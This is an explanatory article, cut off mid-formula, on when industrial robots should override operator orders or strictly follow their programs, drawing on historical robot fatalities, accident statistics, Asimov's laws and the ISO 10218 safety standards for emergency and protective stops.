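# When an industrial robot should override its orders, and when it should follow its program strictly

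## What it means for a robot to follow its program or override an order

An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools or workpieces in a factory. The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) requires it to be automatically controlled, reprogrammable and able to move in at least three axes. Industrial robots weld, paint, assemble and pack products, and load other machines. Many repeat one sequence of movements that a person wrote in advance, and people working nearby rely on that sequence staying the same. But a robot that follows its instructions exactly will also carry out a mistaken one. Whoever designs or buys a robot has to decide when, if ever, it should override an instruction.

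The decision concerns a record 5 million industrial robots, the number operating in the world's factories in 2025 according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots during the year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. The federation also says, in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), that autonomy driven by artificial intelligence makes testing and human oversight more complex and more necessary.

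### A welding robot receives an order to start

For example, a robot arm on a car production line welds car bodies inside a fenced cell with a gate, where a fixture clamps each body in place. The robot has finished one body and stands still. A few minutes ago, a maintenance worker went in to free a stuck clamp. Someone has since shut the gate and pressed the reset button. The fixture hides half the floor from the control panel outside, so the operator cannot tell whether the worker has come out. The line is behind schedule, and the operator presses the button that starts the next cycle.

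If the cell is empty, the robot should start, because any delay loses production. If a worker is still crouching behind the fixture and the robot starts, the arm will swing through his space at working speed. The sensors may offer a little evidence about which is true. For example, a scanner might register a shape near the floor that could be a person or a jacket left on a clamp.

Accidents of this general type have a long history. A guideline from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, adjustment, cleaning or repair. During these tasks, a worker can be within the arm's reach while the power is on. The guideline's description doesn't establish an accident rate, and its reference to a 1986 safety standard indicates that the evidence comes from an older generation of machines.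 The hazard remains a concern, however. ISO's current safety standard for robot cells (ISO, 2025) has separate headings for unexpected start-up, unexpected restart and preventing people from becoming trapped inside the safeguarded space.

OSHA's technical manual on industrial robots lists unexpected movements and unexpected program changes among the causes of contact injuries. It describes a robot's movements as predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, and warns that complex programs contain rare movements that can surprise people. A worker behind the fixture changes the surroundings, and the task program may not allow for that. But a robot that varies its own behaviour in response to such changes is harder for the next worker to predict, so it is too early to conclude that the robot needs more freedom to refuse.

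### Who instructs the robot, and with what

Several people and companies help determine what the welding robot does when the operator presses the button. The manufacturer built the arm and its controller. An integrator, often a separate firm, combined the arm with the welding gun, the fixture, the fence and the sensors to make a working cell. A programmer wrote the sequence of welds. The operator starts, watches and stops the robot. A supervisor directs the operators, sets the pace of the line and may give the robot orders directly.

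These roles overlap in practice. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a company that builds machinery and puts it into service for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a carmaker that assembles its own welding cell takes on that role. The 2021 ISO vocabulary limits the operator to starting, monitoring and stopping the robot, but a December 2025 draft revision (ISO, 2025) adds changing parameters and the program. If that wording survives, some people who can alter the robot's instructions will also count as operators. The draft has no entry for the supervisor, although in a factory the supervisor may well be the person who presses for a late cycle to start.

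A task program is the set of instructions, written before production starts, that fixes what the robot does on the line, such as where the arm travels, where it welds and in what order. An order is an instruction that reaches the robot while it is in service. It may come from the operator, the supervisor or another machine, as when the computer that runs the line signals that the next car body is in position. When the order comes from a machine, perhaps nobody has looked into the cell.

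A robot has a task program and, beneath it, what ISO calls the control program, which defines the robot's basic capabilities and responses. The control program usually exists before installation, and only the manufacturer can modify it afterwards. Because the robot has two programs, the phrase "follow its program" is ambiguous. If the control program halts the arm because a joint is moving too fast, the robot departs from its task program by following its control program.

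Some parts of the control system perform safety functions, which the Machinery Regulation defines as functions that are meant to remove or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase it. The circuit that keeps the arm still while the gate is open performs a safety function, because a fault there exposes a person to the moving arm. The timer that sets the length of each weld ordinarily does not, since a fault in it spoils a weld.

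A robot overrides an order, or its task program, when it sets the instruction aside by stopping, refusing or doing something else. A person who then makes the robot carry out the order overrules the robot. Safety engineers also use "override" in other senses. In ISO's standard for robot cells, the heading "overriding of protective devices" refers to people suspending a safeguard. The draft vocabulary uses the verb both for a person who takes over the steering from a program and for a program that goes against the person's input to prevent a collision.

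### The press debate of 2015

The question of robots refusing orders drew wide attention in November 2015, after two researchers from Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory presented a small humanoid robot at a Washington, D.C., symposium. *Sorry, I Can’t Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) described how the robot refused to walk off the edge of a surface until a person promised to catch it. On 25 November, UPI's *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’* called the ability to say no to humans previously unheard of. Slate's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?* noted that a British tabloid had found the work "terrifying" and that one of Slate's own writers had called it "adorable", if also a bit dangerous.

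The news site Quartz treated it as settled that a robot with dangerous tools on a car production line should always follow its programming precisely. It saw a harder case in cleverer robots that can decide for themselves, which would need some way to reject wrong or dangerous orders.

The Tufts robot does not fit the contrast between a machine that follows its program and one that decides for itself, because it was not deciding by itself in any strong sense. Briggs and Scheutz had written a rule under which the robot may decline an action that could harm someone, including itself, and they had provided for exceptions. In The Conversation, the laboratory explained that the robot rejects commands that break "an ethical principle the robot is programmed to obey". The robot was therefore following its program both when it stopped at the edge and when it walked forward after the promise. The contrast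 still has some merit, since most people would rather stand near a welding arm that repeats itself than near one that improvises.

The same holds in the welding cell. Suppose the program forbids the robot to start while a person may be inside. The operator presses the start button and the arm doesn't move. To the operator this looks like disobedience, but the programmer would say that the program ran as written. The two people have given the robot conflicting instructions, and it has followed the earlier one. It is not obvious which instruction should prevail. The programmer had time to think and no production target to meet that morning, but could not see the cell. The operator can see at least part of it, and may know that the worker is already at lunch.

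A robot can follow its program and override an order at the same time, so a policy that it must "always follow its programming" doesn't settle whether it should override an order. The programmer has to decide how much judgement to give the robot.

### Fixed stops, rule-based refusals and discretionary overrides

A programmer can give the robot no discretion over when to override. A fixed stop is an override that a measured condition triggers, with no weighing of reasons. Emergency stops and protective stops are of this kind. In the welding cell, opening the gate trips a switch that halts the arm, whatever the task program or the operator calls for. The switch responds only to the gate's position, so a gate that swings open by accident stops production just as a worker opening it would. For the same reason, the switch does not protect a worker who is inside with the gate shut behind him, which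 is why that case is difficult.

A rule-based refusal requires more of the machine, because the robot must determine whether the facts of the case fall under the rule the programmer wrote. Suppose the integrator adds a camera to the cell, and the programmer adds a rule that the robot must refuse a start order if the image shows a person. The controller now has to classify the shape behind the fixture. If it mistakes the crouching worker for a jacket, the arm starts. Mistaking the jacket for a worker causes a needless override, in which the robot refuses an order that would have caused no harm. The line then stands idle, and the operator has a little less reason to take the next refusal seriously.

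These two differ in whether the sensing involves measurement or judgment, though the line between them is not perfectly sharp. A floor scanner that halts the arm whenever an object above a set size enters its field is measuring, while software that decides whether the object is a human makes a judgment, even if it also just halts the arm.

In a discretionary override, the robot weighs goals that its programmer did not rank for the case. For example, a controller might have two goals, protecting people and keeping the line moving, but no rule for how likely it must be that a person is present before the first outweighs the second. If the scanner shows an unclear shape and the line is running late, the robot might refuse to start, start at a crawl, or sound a horn and wait ten seconds before starting. Any of these actions could turn out well, but the programmer did not choose any of them.

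Fixed stops, rule-based refusals and discretionary overrides all result from the robot's programming, so a more useful way to distinguish them is by what the programmer can predict beforehand. With a fixed stop, the programmer can predict what the robot will do for any given sensor reading. With a rule-based refusal, the programmer can say what the robot *should* do in a given situation, but not whether it will identify the situation correctly. With a discretionary override, the programmer could know every fact about the cell and still be unable to predict whether the arm will move. These differences are a matter of degree, since a long rule with many exceptions can be nearly as hard to predict as a balance of goals. But predictability matters to a worker at the gate, who needs to know what the robot will do.

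### Why Asimov's Three Laws are not a specification

The best-known answer to this question comes from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he set out in a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Ackerman opens *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, his report on the Tufts work for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, with the full text of the laws. He then argues that obeying the Second without question is sometimes not the best thing for a robot to do.

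Asimov's First Law forbids the welding robot to start if the worker is inside the cell, but nobody knows whether he is, and the law does not mention probability. If any chance of harm counts, the robot never starts, because no sensor can rule out a person with certainty. If only harm that is certain counts, the robot starts even with an unidentified shape behind the fixture. Asimov also did not define what harm includes. Welding produces fumes, sparks and noise in every cycle, and a programmer would need to know which of these the law forbids, and in what amounts. The Tufts laboratory met a similar difficulty with a household example in which a robot throws a ball out of a window. The same action may land the ball harmlessly in the yard or make a driver swerve and crash.

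"Order" is also poorly defined. The Second Law covers orders from any human, so the operator who presses start and a worker inside the robot's work area who shouts "stop" have equal standing. Avoiding harm may settle that dispute, but not one between an operator who wants the left door welded first and a supervisor who wants the right door first. A start signal from the line's computer may not count as an order. It is unclear whether the task program counts as one. If it does, the robot is under standing orders from a programmer who may have left the company.

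The ban on harmful inaction causes the most trouble in a factory. If the arm has stopped with the worker pinned against the fixture, staying still injures him, so a robot under the First Law would have to work out which way to move and then do so. The ban also covers dangers that the robot did not create. If a worker were about to step into the path of a forklift outside the fence, a literal reading would require the welding robot to intervene, perhaps by swinging its arm out to block his way, and unexpected movements like that injure people.

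Even the ranking of Asimov's laws is doubtful as engineering, because few factory owners would buy a robot that followed it. Ackerman pointed out that the Tufts robot had in effect swapped the Second and Third Laws, since it refused orders that would have damaged it. Under Asimov's ranking, it would have had to go over the edge. Similarly, if an operator mistyped a coordinate in an empty welding cell, the robot would have to drive its welding gun into the fixture, because no person is in danger and an order outranks the robot's own survival.

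## Deciding whether the robot needs any judgement

Under strict execution, a robot carries out its task program and its orders without judging whether they are sensible, though it can still have fixed stops. Whoever specifies the robot has to decide whether those stops are enough, or whether it also needs rule-based refusals or discretionary overrides. Three early deaths are useful evidence, because the machines had almost no judgement and the accounts give some idea of what would have saved the workers.

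### Three deaths between 1979 and 1984

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, went up to the third level of the storage racks, where a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running struck him from behind and killed him. The vehicle was part of an automated system, built by Litton Systems, that stored and fetched parts. Sullivan (1987), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, wrote for the Michigan Court of Appeals that Williams was investigating a malfunction, but according to Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, he was fetching parts by hand because the inventory system had a fault. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family alleged that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton argued that it had supplied a lockout, which keeps the machinery off while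 people are inside, and that Ford had let Williams in without using it.

A fixed stop that cut power to the vehicles when anyone entered the racks would probably have saved him, whatever his reason for being there. A rule-based refusal to move vehicles on any level where a person is present would have required a way to detect him, and a designer who had that could have connected it directly to the power supply. The rule might also have been less dependable than a fixed stop. Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, called the machine "malfunctioning". If the fault was in the controller, a rule running on the same controller could have failed with it.

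Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while repairing a robot. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Posch writes that Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally started the robot while it was in manual mode. The arm crushed him, and his colleagues could not stop it because they did not know the controls.

The plant had a fixed stop, but it responded to the fence and not to a person. A second stop, triggered by weight on the floor or a broken light beam, might have kept the arm still. But some repairs need the power on while the technician is within reach, and the technician would have to switch such a sensor off for those. A robot with a rule against starting while someone was in reach could have refused the order Urada gave by mistake. It would have needed the same sensors, though, and it would have had nothing to interpret,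 since any person that close was in danger.

The third death is the best documented. *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, describes a die-casting plant where a robot took each casting from the machine, dipped it in a quench tank and placed it in a trim press. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. On 21 July 1984, an operator with 15 years' experience got within the robot's reach while it was running, either over the safety rail or through a gap beside it. One gap, next to the interlocked gate, was 32 inches wide. He had an air hose with him and may have been clearing scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, then stalled and kept pressing on his chest. A colleague heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before coming to look. Rescuers couldn't move the robot with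 its own hand-held controller and had to fetch one from another robot. The operator died five days later.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) explained that the robot kept pressing because its controller was still driving it along the programmed path. The company had installed the pole for safety, to limit erratic movements of the arm. The three NIOSH researchers suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction, and mentioned that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. This reversal counts as a fixed stop, even though the robot moves. It might have saved the operator, whereas halting on contact would have left him pinned. A fence without gaps, which the company put up afterwards, would have made any override less necessary. A rule for refusing orders would not have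 helped, because the robot was mid-cycle and nobody had given it an order.

### Four arguments for strict execution

The first argument is that workers can learn a fixed cycle and keep out of its way. But the operator who died in 1984 had surely learned his robot's cycle, and that may have made things worse. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a notice from the US public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, suggested that he had become overconfident about working around the running machine. NIOSH wanted trainers to tell workers not to assume that a stopped robot will stay stopped, or that a robot repeating one motion will keep to that motion. A robot may be standing still because its program is waiting for a signal, and a worker at the gate can't tell whether it is waiting or switched off.

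*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes two deaths of this sort. In one, a light sensor was tripped by accident and a robotic platform struck the worker. In the other, a moulding machine cycled automatically while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. Both machines may have followed their programs perfectly. A robot that strictly follows its program is predictable to someone who knows the program and the state of every input, but a worker inside the cell often knows neither.

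The argument is stronger against overrides that move the arm than against overrides that keep it still. If a robot swerves around an obstacle, it may hit someone standing in a place that was clear in every earlier cycle. A needless halt won't hit anyone, but it gives people a reason to enter the cell. Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17 deaths, and in 12 of them the worker was unjamming a machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A robot that often halts needlessly will bring more people into the cell for this kind of work.

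Engineers can also check a fixed program before anyone relies on it. NIOSH recommended stopping the robot at each intermediate step during programming and looking for places where it could trap a person. With 27 steps in a fixed order, this takes an afternoon. If ten yes-or-no sensor readings can each alter the path, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations to try. If the robot's behaviour depends on a camera image, nobody can try every case, so engineers have to test a sample of images and hope that it resembles the images the camera will capture in service.

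I find this the most convincing of the four arguments, but a check only reveals the hazards that someone looks for.

Anyone could have measured the gap between the robot's back end and the pole, but according to Sanderson and colleagues, neither the operator nor the management had recognised the danger.

One argument for a robot that always responds to the same inputs in the same way is that an investigator can repeat the inputs and reproduce the fault. That works only if someone recorded the inputs. Wanda Holbrook, another Michigan factory worker, was inspecting machinery when a robot struck her in the head and killed her. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* reports that her widower's lawsuit alleged the robot should never have been able to reach the area where she was. ISHN's *How dangerous are robotics to workplace safety really*, a trade magazine article about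 what appears to be the same death, said that it was unclear how the robot got there and that it might be impossible to find out, since colleagues found her only afterwards. By contrast, an engineer who has the stored image can usually get image-recognition software to repeat its answer. A robot that applies a rule and logs its sensor readings may therefore be easier to investigate than a simpler robot that logs nothing.

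Finally, strict execution should make responsibility easier to trace, because some person programmed or ordered whatever the robot did, but the Williams case shows that responsibility can still be hard to settle. A jury awarded Williams's family $10 million against Litton, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. The courts were still dealing with that claim in December 1989, almost eleven years after the death. If the robot had had discretion, the lawyers could also have argued about whether a programmer is responsible for a choice he did not make.

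### Two arguments for giving the robot some judgement

No programmer can foresee everything that will happen in a factory. Clamps stick, parts arrive bent, and people turn up where the program assumes an empty floor. A rule-based refusal covers only the kinds of situation its programmer thought of, while a discretionary override might cope with others. But nobody can have tested the override in a situation that nobody thought of, so unforeseen situations are a weaker argument for giving the robot judgement than they seem.

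The deaths described above were also foreseeable. Programmers could have known that people go into robot cells, even if they could not have known that a particular man would bring an air hose into one on a Saturday afternoon. With a fixed stop, such as a light beam that halts the arm whenever anything crosses it, the designer does not need to imagine why someone might cross.

The other argument is that the person giving an order may not know what the robot's sensors detect. One of four Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues list resembles the welding cell example. A worker started a welding robot while a second worker was still within its reach, and the robot pushed the second worker into the positioning fixture and killed him. The person who gave the order apparently did not know that it was harmful. If the robot had been able to detect the second worker, refusing to start would have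 saved him.

Even so, a floor sensor that blocked the start would have done the same without any judgement. Judgement becomes useful when no simple measurement separates the dangerous case from the harmless one, as with the crouching worker and the jacket in the welding cell. Then the designer can either block the start whenever anything is in the cell and accept the lost production, or have software decide what it is.

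### What the accident records contain

A few well-known deaths may not be typical, so it helps to look at larger collections of cases. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the US Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each account to confirm that a robot was involved. The census draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, of which 34 (83%) involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile robots. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker.

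The accounts mention maintenance of the robot in 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%). This is a minimum, because some accounts are too short to show what the worker was doing. The share rose from 42% in the first thirteen years to 73% in the last thirteen, but the accounts also became more detailed, so maintenance may not have become a more common cause. For traditional robots, Layne advised enforcing the guarded area and shutting off and locking out the power during non-routine work, neither of which requires the robot to judge an order.

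*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers injuries that workers mostly survived. It identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe-injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 (70%), mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 (30%), mostly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers called for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. These require better sensing, which a fixed stop can use as well as a rule can.

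The largest collection is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which began with 2,399 insurance claims that matched its keywords. Three reviewers read each claim and kept 1,076. Fixed-base robots were involved in 87.1% of these and mobile robots in 5.9%, and the type of robot was unclear in the rest. Most of the injuries were minor, and many had little to do with how a robot responds to orders. Overexertion and similar strains made up 20.6% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips 10.6%. In 18.8% the robot had no power, so no override could have helped.

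Maintenance is a common setting for robot accidents outside the United States too. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that robot accidents in Japan most commonly happened when people entered the working area for maintenance and inspection. In older surveys cited by CDC, unauthorised entry accounted for only 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden, a smaller share than programming and repair. If those proportions still hold, a designer should worry less about intruders than about people whose job takes them inside, though workers also bypass safeguards.

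All these counts are incomplete. CDC called the 1984 death the first documented one in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier. Keyword searches also return cases that don't belong, such as a 2023 entry headed "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot". Suresh and colleagues reported that yearly claims fell by 51% over the study period, but they could not calculate rates without reliable employee numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from safer robots.

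A more serious gap is that these records don't show how often strict execution prevented harm, because they include only cases where someone was injured. When a worker steps back because he knows where the arm will go next, nobody files a report. The records also don't show how often a refusal would have prevented an injury. To count those cases, researchers would need to know whether someone had ordered the movement and what the sensors registered beforehand. In Ohio, the reviewers could not even tell whether the robot was in a cage for 55% of the claims.

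EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* reports an economic study in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. The American Council on Science and Health's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* adds that the study found no effect on more severe injuries. But the study compares workplaces with more and fewer robots. Comparing strict robots with robots that can refuse orders would require logs of refusals, near misses and hours worked from both kinds.

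### Which features of a job call for which override

Without such a comparison, the choice has to depend on the job itself. It is best made separately for each hazard, because one robot may need a fixed stop to protect people and a rule for handling unusual parts.

Whether the robot needs any judgement depends first on who can enter the cell. If nobody can get in while the power is on, a gate switch and a lockout may be enough. If people go in regularly, the robot needs to detect them. A fixed stop should handle this wherever a sensor can measure presence directly. A rule-based refusal is worth adding where a sensor can't, such as on the floor behind the fixture in the welding cell.

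The variety of the parts matters in a similar way. When every part is the same, a part with the wrong weight or position is a fault, and a measured limit will catch it. If the parts vary, a heavy one may be normal. The robot then needs a rule, because it may have to recognise what it is holding before it can tell whether an order to cut or press it is dangerous.

If stopping is safe, the robot can stop whenever it is in doubt, and a mistaken stop only means lost production. If stopping isn't safe, the programmer has to choose a safe state, which is the condition the machine must reach when it stops working normally. A robot pouring molten metal, for example, might have to tip the ladle upright before it halts. This can still be a fixed stop if the same sequence is right in every case. If the right action depends on the circumstances, the programmer needs rules, and there is a case for giving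 the robot discretion only if the programmer cannot write adequate ones.

The faster harm can happen, the less time a robot has to judge what to do. ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics* lists the difficulty of avoiding a hazard as a factor in risk assessment, along with the severity of the injury and the worker's exposure, and speed makes avoidance harder. An arm moving at 2 metres a second travels 60 centimetres while software spends 0.3 seconds classifying an image, so a fixed stop is usually better once the arm is moving near people. Rule-based refusals are well suited to start orders, because a robot that is standing still can take ten seconds to assess one.

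A robot also has less need for discretion when harm develops slowly, because it can stop and ask a person. Discretion is useful only in the narrow range of cases where harm comes too fast for a person to decide but slowly enough for the robot to weigh its options, and where stopping would not be safe.

The table applies these features to five invented jobs.

| Job | Who can enter | Parts | Effect of halting | Speed of harm | Override |
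|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding in a small, fully visible cell | Maintenance staff, with the power locked out | Identical | Safe | Under a second | Fixed stops only |
| Welding in a large cell with hidden floor | Maintenance staff, several times a shift | Identical | Safe | Under a second | Fixed stops, plus a rule for refusing start orders |
| Cutting open mixed electronic waste | Nobody during cutting | Varied, some with batteries | Usually safe before the cut | Seconds | Fixed stops, plus a rule for refusing items that may contain a battery |
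| Pouring molten metal | Nobody during pouring | Identical | Unsafe in mid-pour | Seconds | Fixed stop that tips the ladle upright first |
| Dismantling equipment in a sealed radioactive room | Nobody | Each one different | A half-cut piece may fall | Too fast for the remote operator | Fixed limits on force and reach, with possible discretion over how to put a piece down |

Even in the last case, before giving the robot discretion, the programmer should check whether he has merely left a decision unmade. *Safety must come before profits in deploying humanoids* (Park, 2026) gives the example of an order to "work quickly but safely". People interpret this order from context, but it gives a machine two conflicting goals. If the factory would always put safety first, the programmer can write that down, along with the speed the robot must work at when a person is near. The robot then no longer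 needs discretion for that order.

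## Building stops that override the program without judgement

A fixed stop is useful only if it still works when the rest of the robot has gone wrong. In the die-casting death of 1984, the controller kept the arm pressing on the operator, so a stop written into the task program would have depended on that same controller. Designers therefore give a fixed stop its own sensors, logic and means of cutting power to the motors.

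### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a worker opens the gate of the welding cell while the arm is moving. A switch on the gate has two contacts, each in its own circuit, and opening the gate breaks both circuits. They lead to a safety controller, a small computer that only monitors such inputs and cuts power. When either circuit breaks, the safety controller signals the motor drives to slow the arm. A fraction of a second later, it cuts power to the motors, whether or not the arm has slowed. Brakes on the joints then hold the arm in place. Springs close the brakes unless an electric current holds them open, so a power cut also applies them.

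The gate switch has two circuits so that if a contact sticks in one, the other still opens. The safety controller compares the two, detects the mismatch and blocks a restart until someone repairs the switch. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, treats a safety function as a chain of input, logic and output. Diagrams reproduced by Certifico, a publisher of machine safety documents, show a single chain, a single chain with added test equipment, and two chains side by side, which is the design the gate switch uses.

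Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the brakes halt the arm. This needs the fewest working parts, but the arm may leave its path while braking. In a category 1 stop, as at the gate, the motors slow the arm before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm and then keep their power, which lets the robot resume quickly. Because the powered motors could move the arm again, a safety function has to check that it stays still. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, calls this a monitored standstill.

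Keeping this path out of the task program also makes the stops easier to check. Programmers edit the task program whenever a new car model arrives. If the stops were part of it, any edit could disable one, so someone would have to check them all again after every change. The safety controller's program is short and rarely changes, so engineers can check it thoroughly once and then lock it.

The task program can still receive information from the safety controller. For example, it may read that the gate is open and switch off the welding current. But it can't restore power to the motors, and neither can an order from the operator or the line's computer. The same separation can restrain a learned controller, as long as the stop doesn't rely on anything the controller has learned.

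### Emergency stop, protective stop, enabling device and reduced speed

ISO 10218 has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, which counts as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished cell. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on standards committees for robot safety, gives Part 2's default performance levels for four common safety functions in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A performance level (PL) grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, from a to e, with e the strictest.

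| Safety function | What triggers it | What it does | Default level | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Ends all hazardous functions of the machine | PL c | Always |
| Protective stop | A device such as a gate switch, light curtain or floor scanner | Ends the hazardous functions that the device guards against | PL d | Always |
| Enabling function | A person lets go of a hand-held switch, or grips it too hard | Triggers a protective stop | PL d | Under certain conditions |
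| Reduced speed | A person selects a reduced-speed mode | Keeps the speed at or below a set value, at most 250 mm/s | PL d | Always |

The emergency stop probably has the lowest level because it is a backup. It works only if somebody sees the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time, so a designer can't count on it as the main protection. In the 1984 accident, at least ten minutes passed before anyone came to look. A protective stop acts without anyone's help, and people walk into the cell assuming it has worked.

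An enabling device is a three-position switch for people who have to work near a powered robot, usually to teach it new positions or find a fault. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position. A startled person may let go or clench their hand, and either action stops the robot without the person having to decide to stop it.

Reduced speed gives that person time to react. At 250 mm/s, an arm covers about 12 cm in half a second, compared with a metre at 2 m/s. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American National Standards Institute, the standard calls for a mode selector that people can lock in each position, such as a key switch. It also sets requirements for automatic operation and for manual operation at reduced and high speed. A technician can therefore turn the key to reduced speed and take it into the cell. A speed limit and an enabling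 device might have saved Kenji Urada, because the robot he started by accident would have moved slowly and only while he held the device.

After a protective stop, closing the gate must not by itself restart the robot. A restart interlock keeps the robot stopped until someone presses a reset button, and a separate start command then begins the cycle. In the welding cell, someone has already pressed reset, so the interlock no longer protects a worker behind the fixture. The integrator could connect the safety controller to a scanner that covers the hidden floor, so that the reset has no effect while anything is there.

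### Performance levels as failures per hour

ISO 13849-1 defines each performance level by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The table takes the ranges from Certifico and converts them for a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year, roughly three shifts on weekdays.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | Failures a year among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
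| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 17 to 56 years | 18 to 60 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 56 to 167 years | 6 to 18 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 167 to 1,667 years | 0.6 to 6 |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it, whether or not anyone is injured. If both contacts of a gate switch stick on Monday, the fault does no harm until someone opens the gate while the arm is moving, and a test on Tuesday morning might find it first. On a single robot, the risk of a dangerous failure can look remote even at PL b. But a carmaker with 1,000 robots whose gate switches only just met PL d could expect about six such failures a year, which is a good reason to test the switches regularly.

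A designer can work out the required level from three judgements: how serious the injury would be, how often or for how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. In the welding cell, the arm could kill someone, people enter only a few times a shift, and a person behind the fixture could hardly get out of the way. Under ISO 13849-1, this gives PL d, which is also the default for a protective stop.

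A stop can have a high performance level even if its designer chose the wrong condition to measure. The gate switch in the welding cell could reach PL e and still fail to protect a worker who is inside with the gate shut. Performance levels also don't measure how often a stop trips needlessly. A light curtain that trips on welding sparks may have an excellent rating, but workers may soon bypass it.

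### What changed from the 2011 edition

The 2011 edition required nearly every safety function to reach PL d with a category 3 architecture, in which a single fault can't disable the function. The 2025 edition instead sets a level for each function, with PL c as the default for the emergency stop. A designer can accept the default or justify a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment.

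IBF Solutions describes the annex that sets these levels as informative, meaning optional guidance. However, ISO's table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, which makes it part of the requirements. A buyer should therefore ask an integrator who has chosen a lower level to show the risk assessment.

The new edition also requires more of manufacturers. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) wrote that Part 1 used to require just a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. She led the ISO working group on the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. In her view, every manufacturer, including her own, has gaps to close. She also noted that Part 2 applies to factories that buy a robot and build the cell themselves, although many may not realise it.

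Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard by themselves, and Class II is for all the others. ISO added a test that measures the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. The safety functions of a Class I robot usually need only PL b, which is reasonable because the arm can do little damage even if its controls fail. But the class does not account for the tool, and a weak arm holding a scalpel can still cut someone. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" for a similar reason. Whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task program.

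In the United States, the standard is now ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which reproduces both ISO parts in full. A3 (2025), the automation industry's trade association, announced its publication on 9 September 2025. ANSI gives 29 October 2025 as the publication date of the complete set, which includes a third part for companies that use robot cells. The third part matters for fixed stops because the user, not the integrator, decides who holds the keys and how often to test the switches.

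The standard gained legal weight in the European Union on 7 September 2026, when *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows a listed standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption may not last long, because the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive and its list on 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission expects to publish a first list under the Regulation before the end of 2026, possibly with restrictions where a standard doesn't meet the new requirements. Anyone who puts a cell into service in early 2027 should check whether ISO 10218 is on that list and with what restrictions. The Regulation also has its own rules on stop commands, which affect who may overrule a robot.

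### How much distance a moving robot needs

A robot without a fence needs a fixed stop that acts before a person can reach the arm. In speed and separation monitoring, a scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops if that distance falls below a minimum. ISO makes its annex on this separation distance normative. With constant speeds, the minimum distance S is:

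S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches.
- v_r is the speed at which the robot approaches the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot begins to brake.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot stands still.
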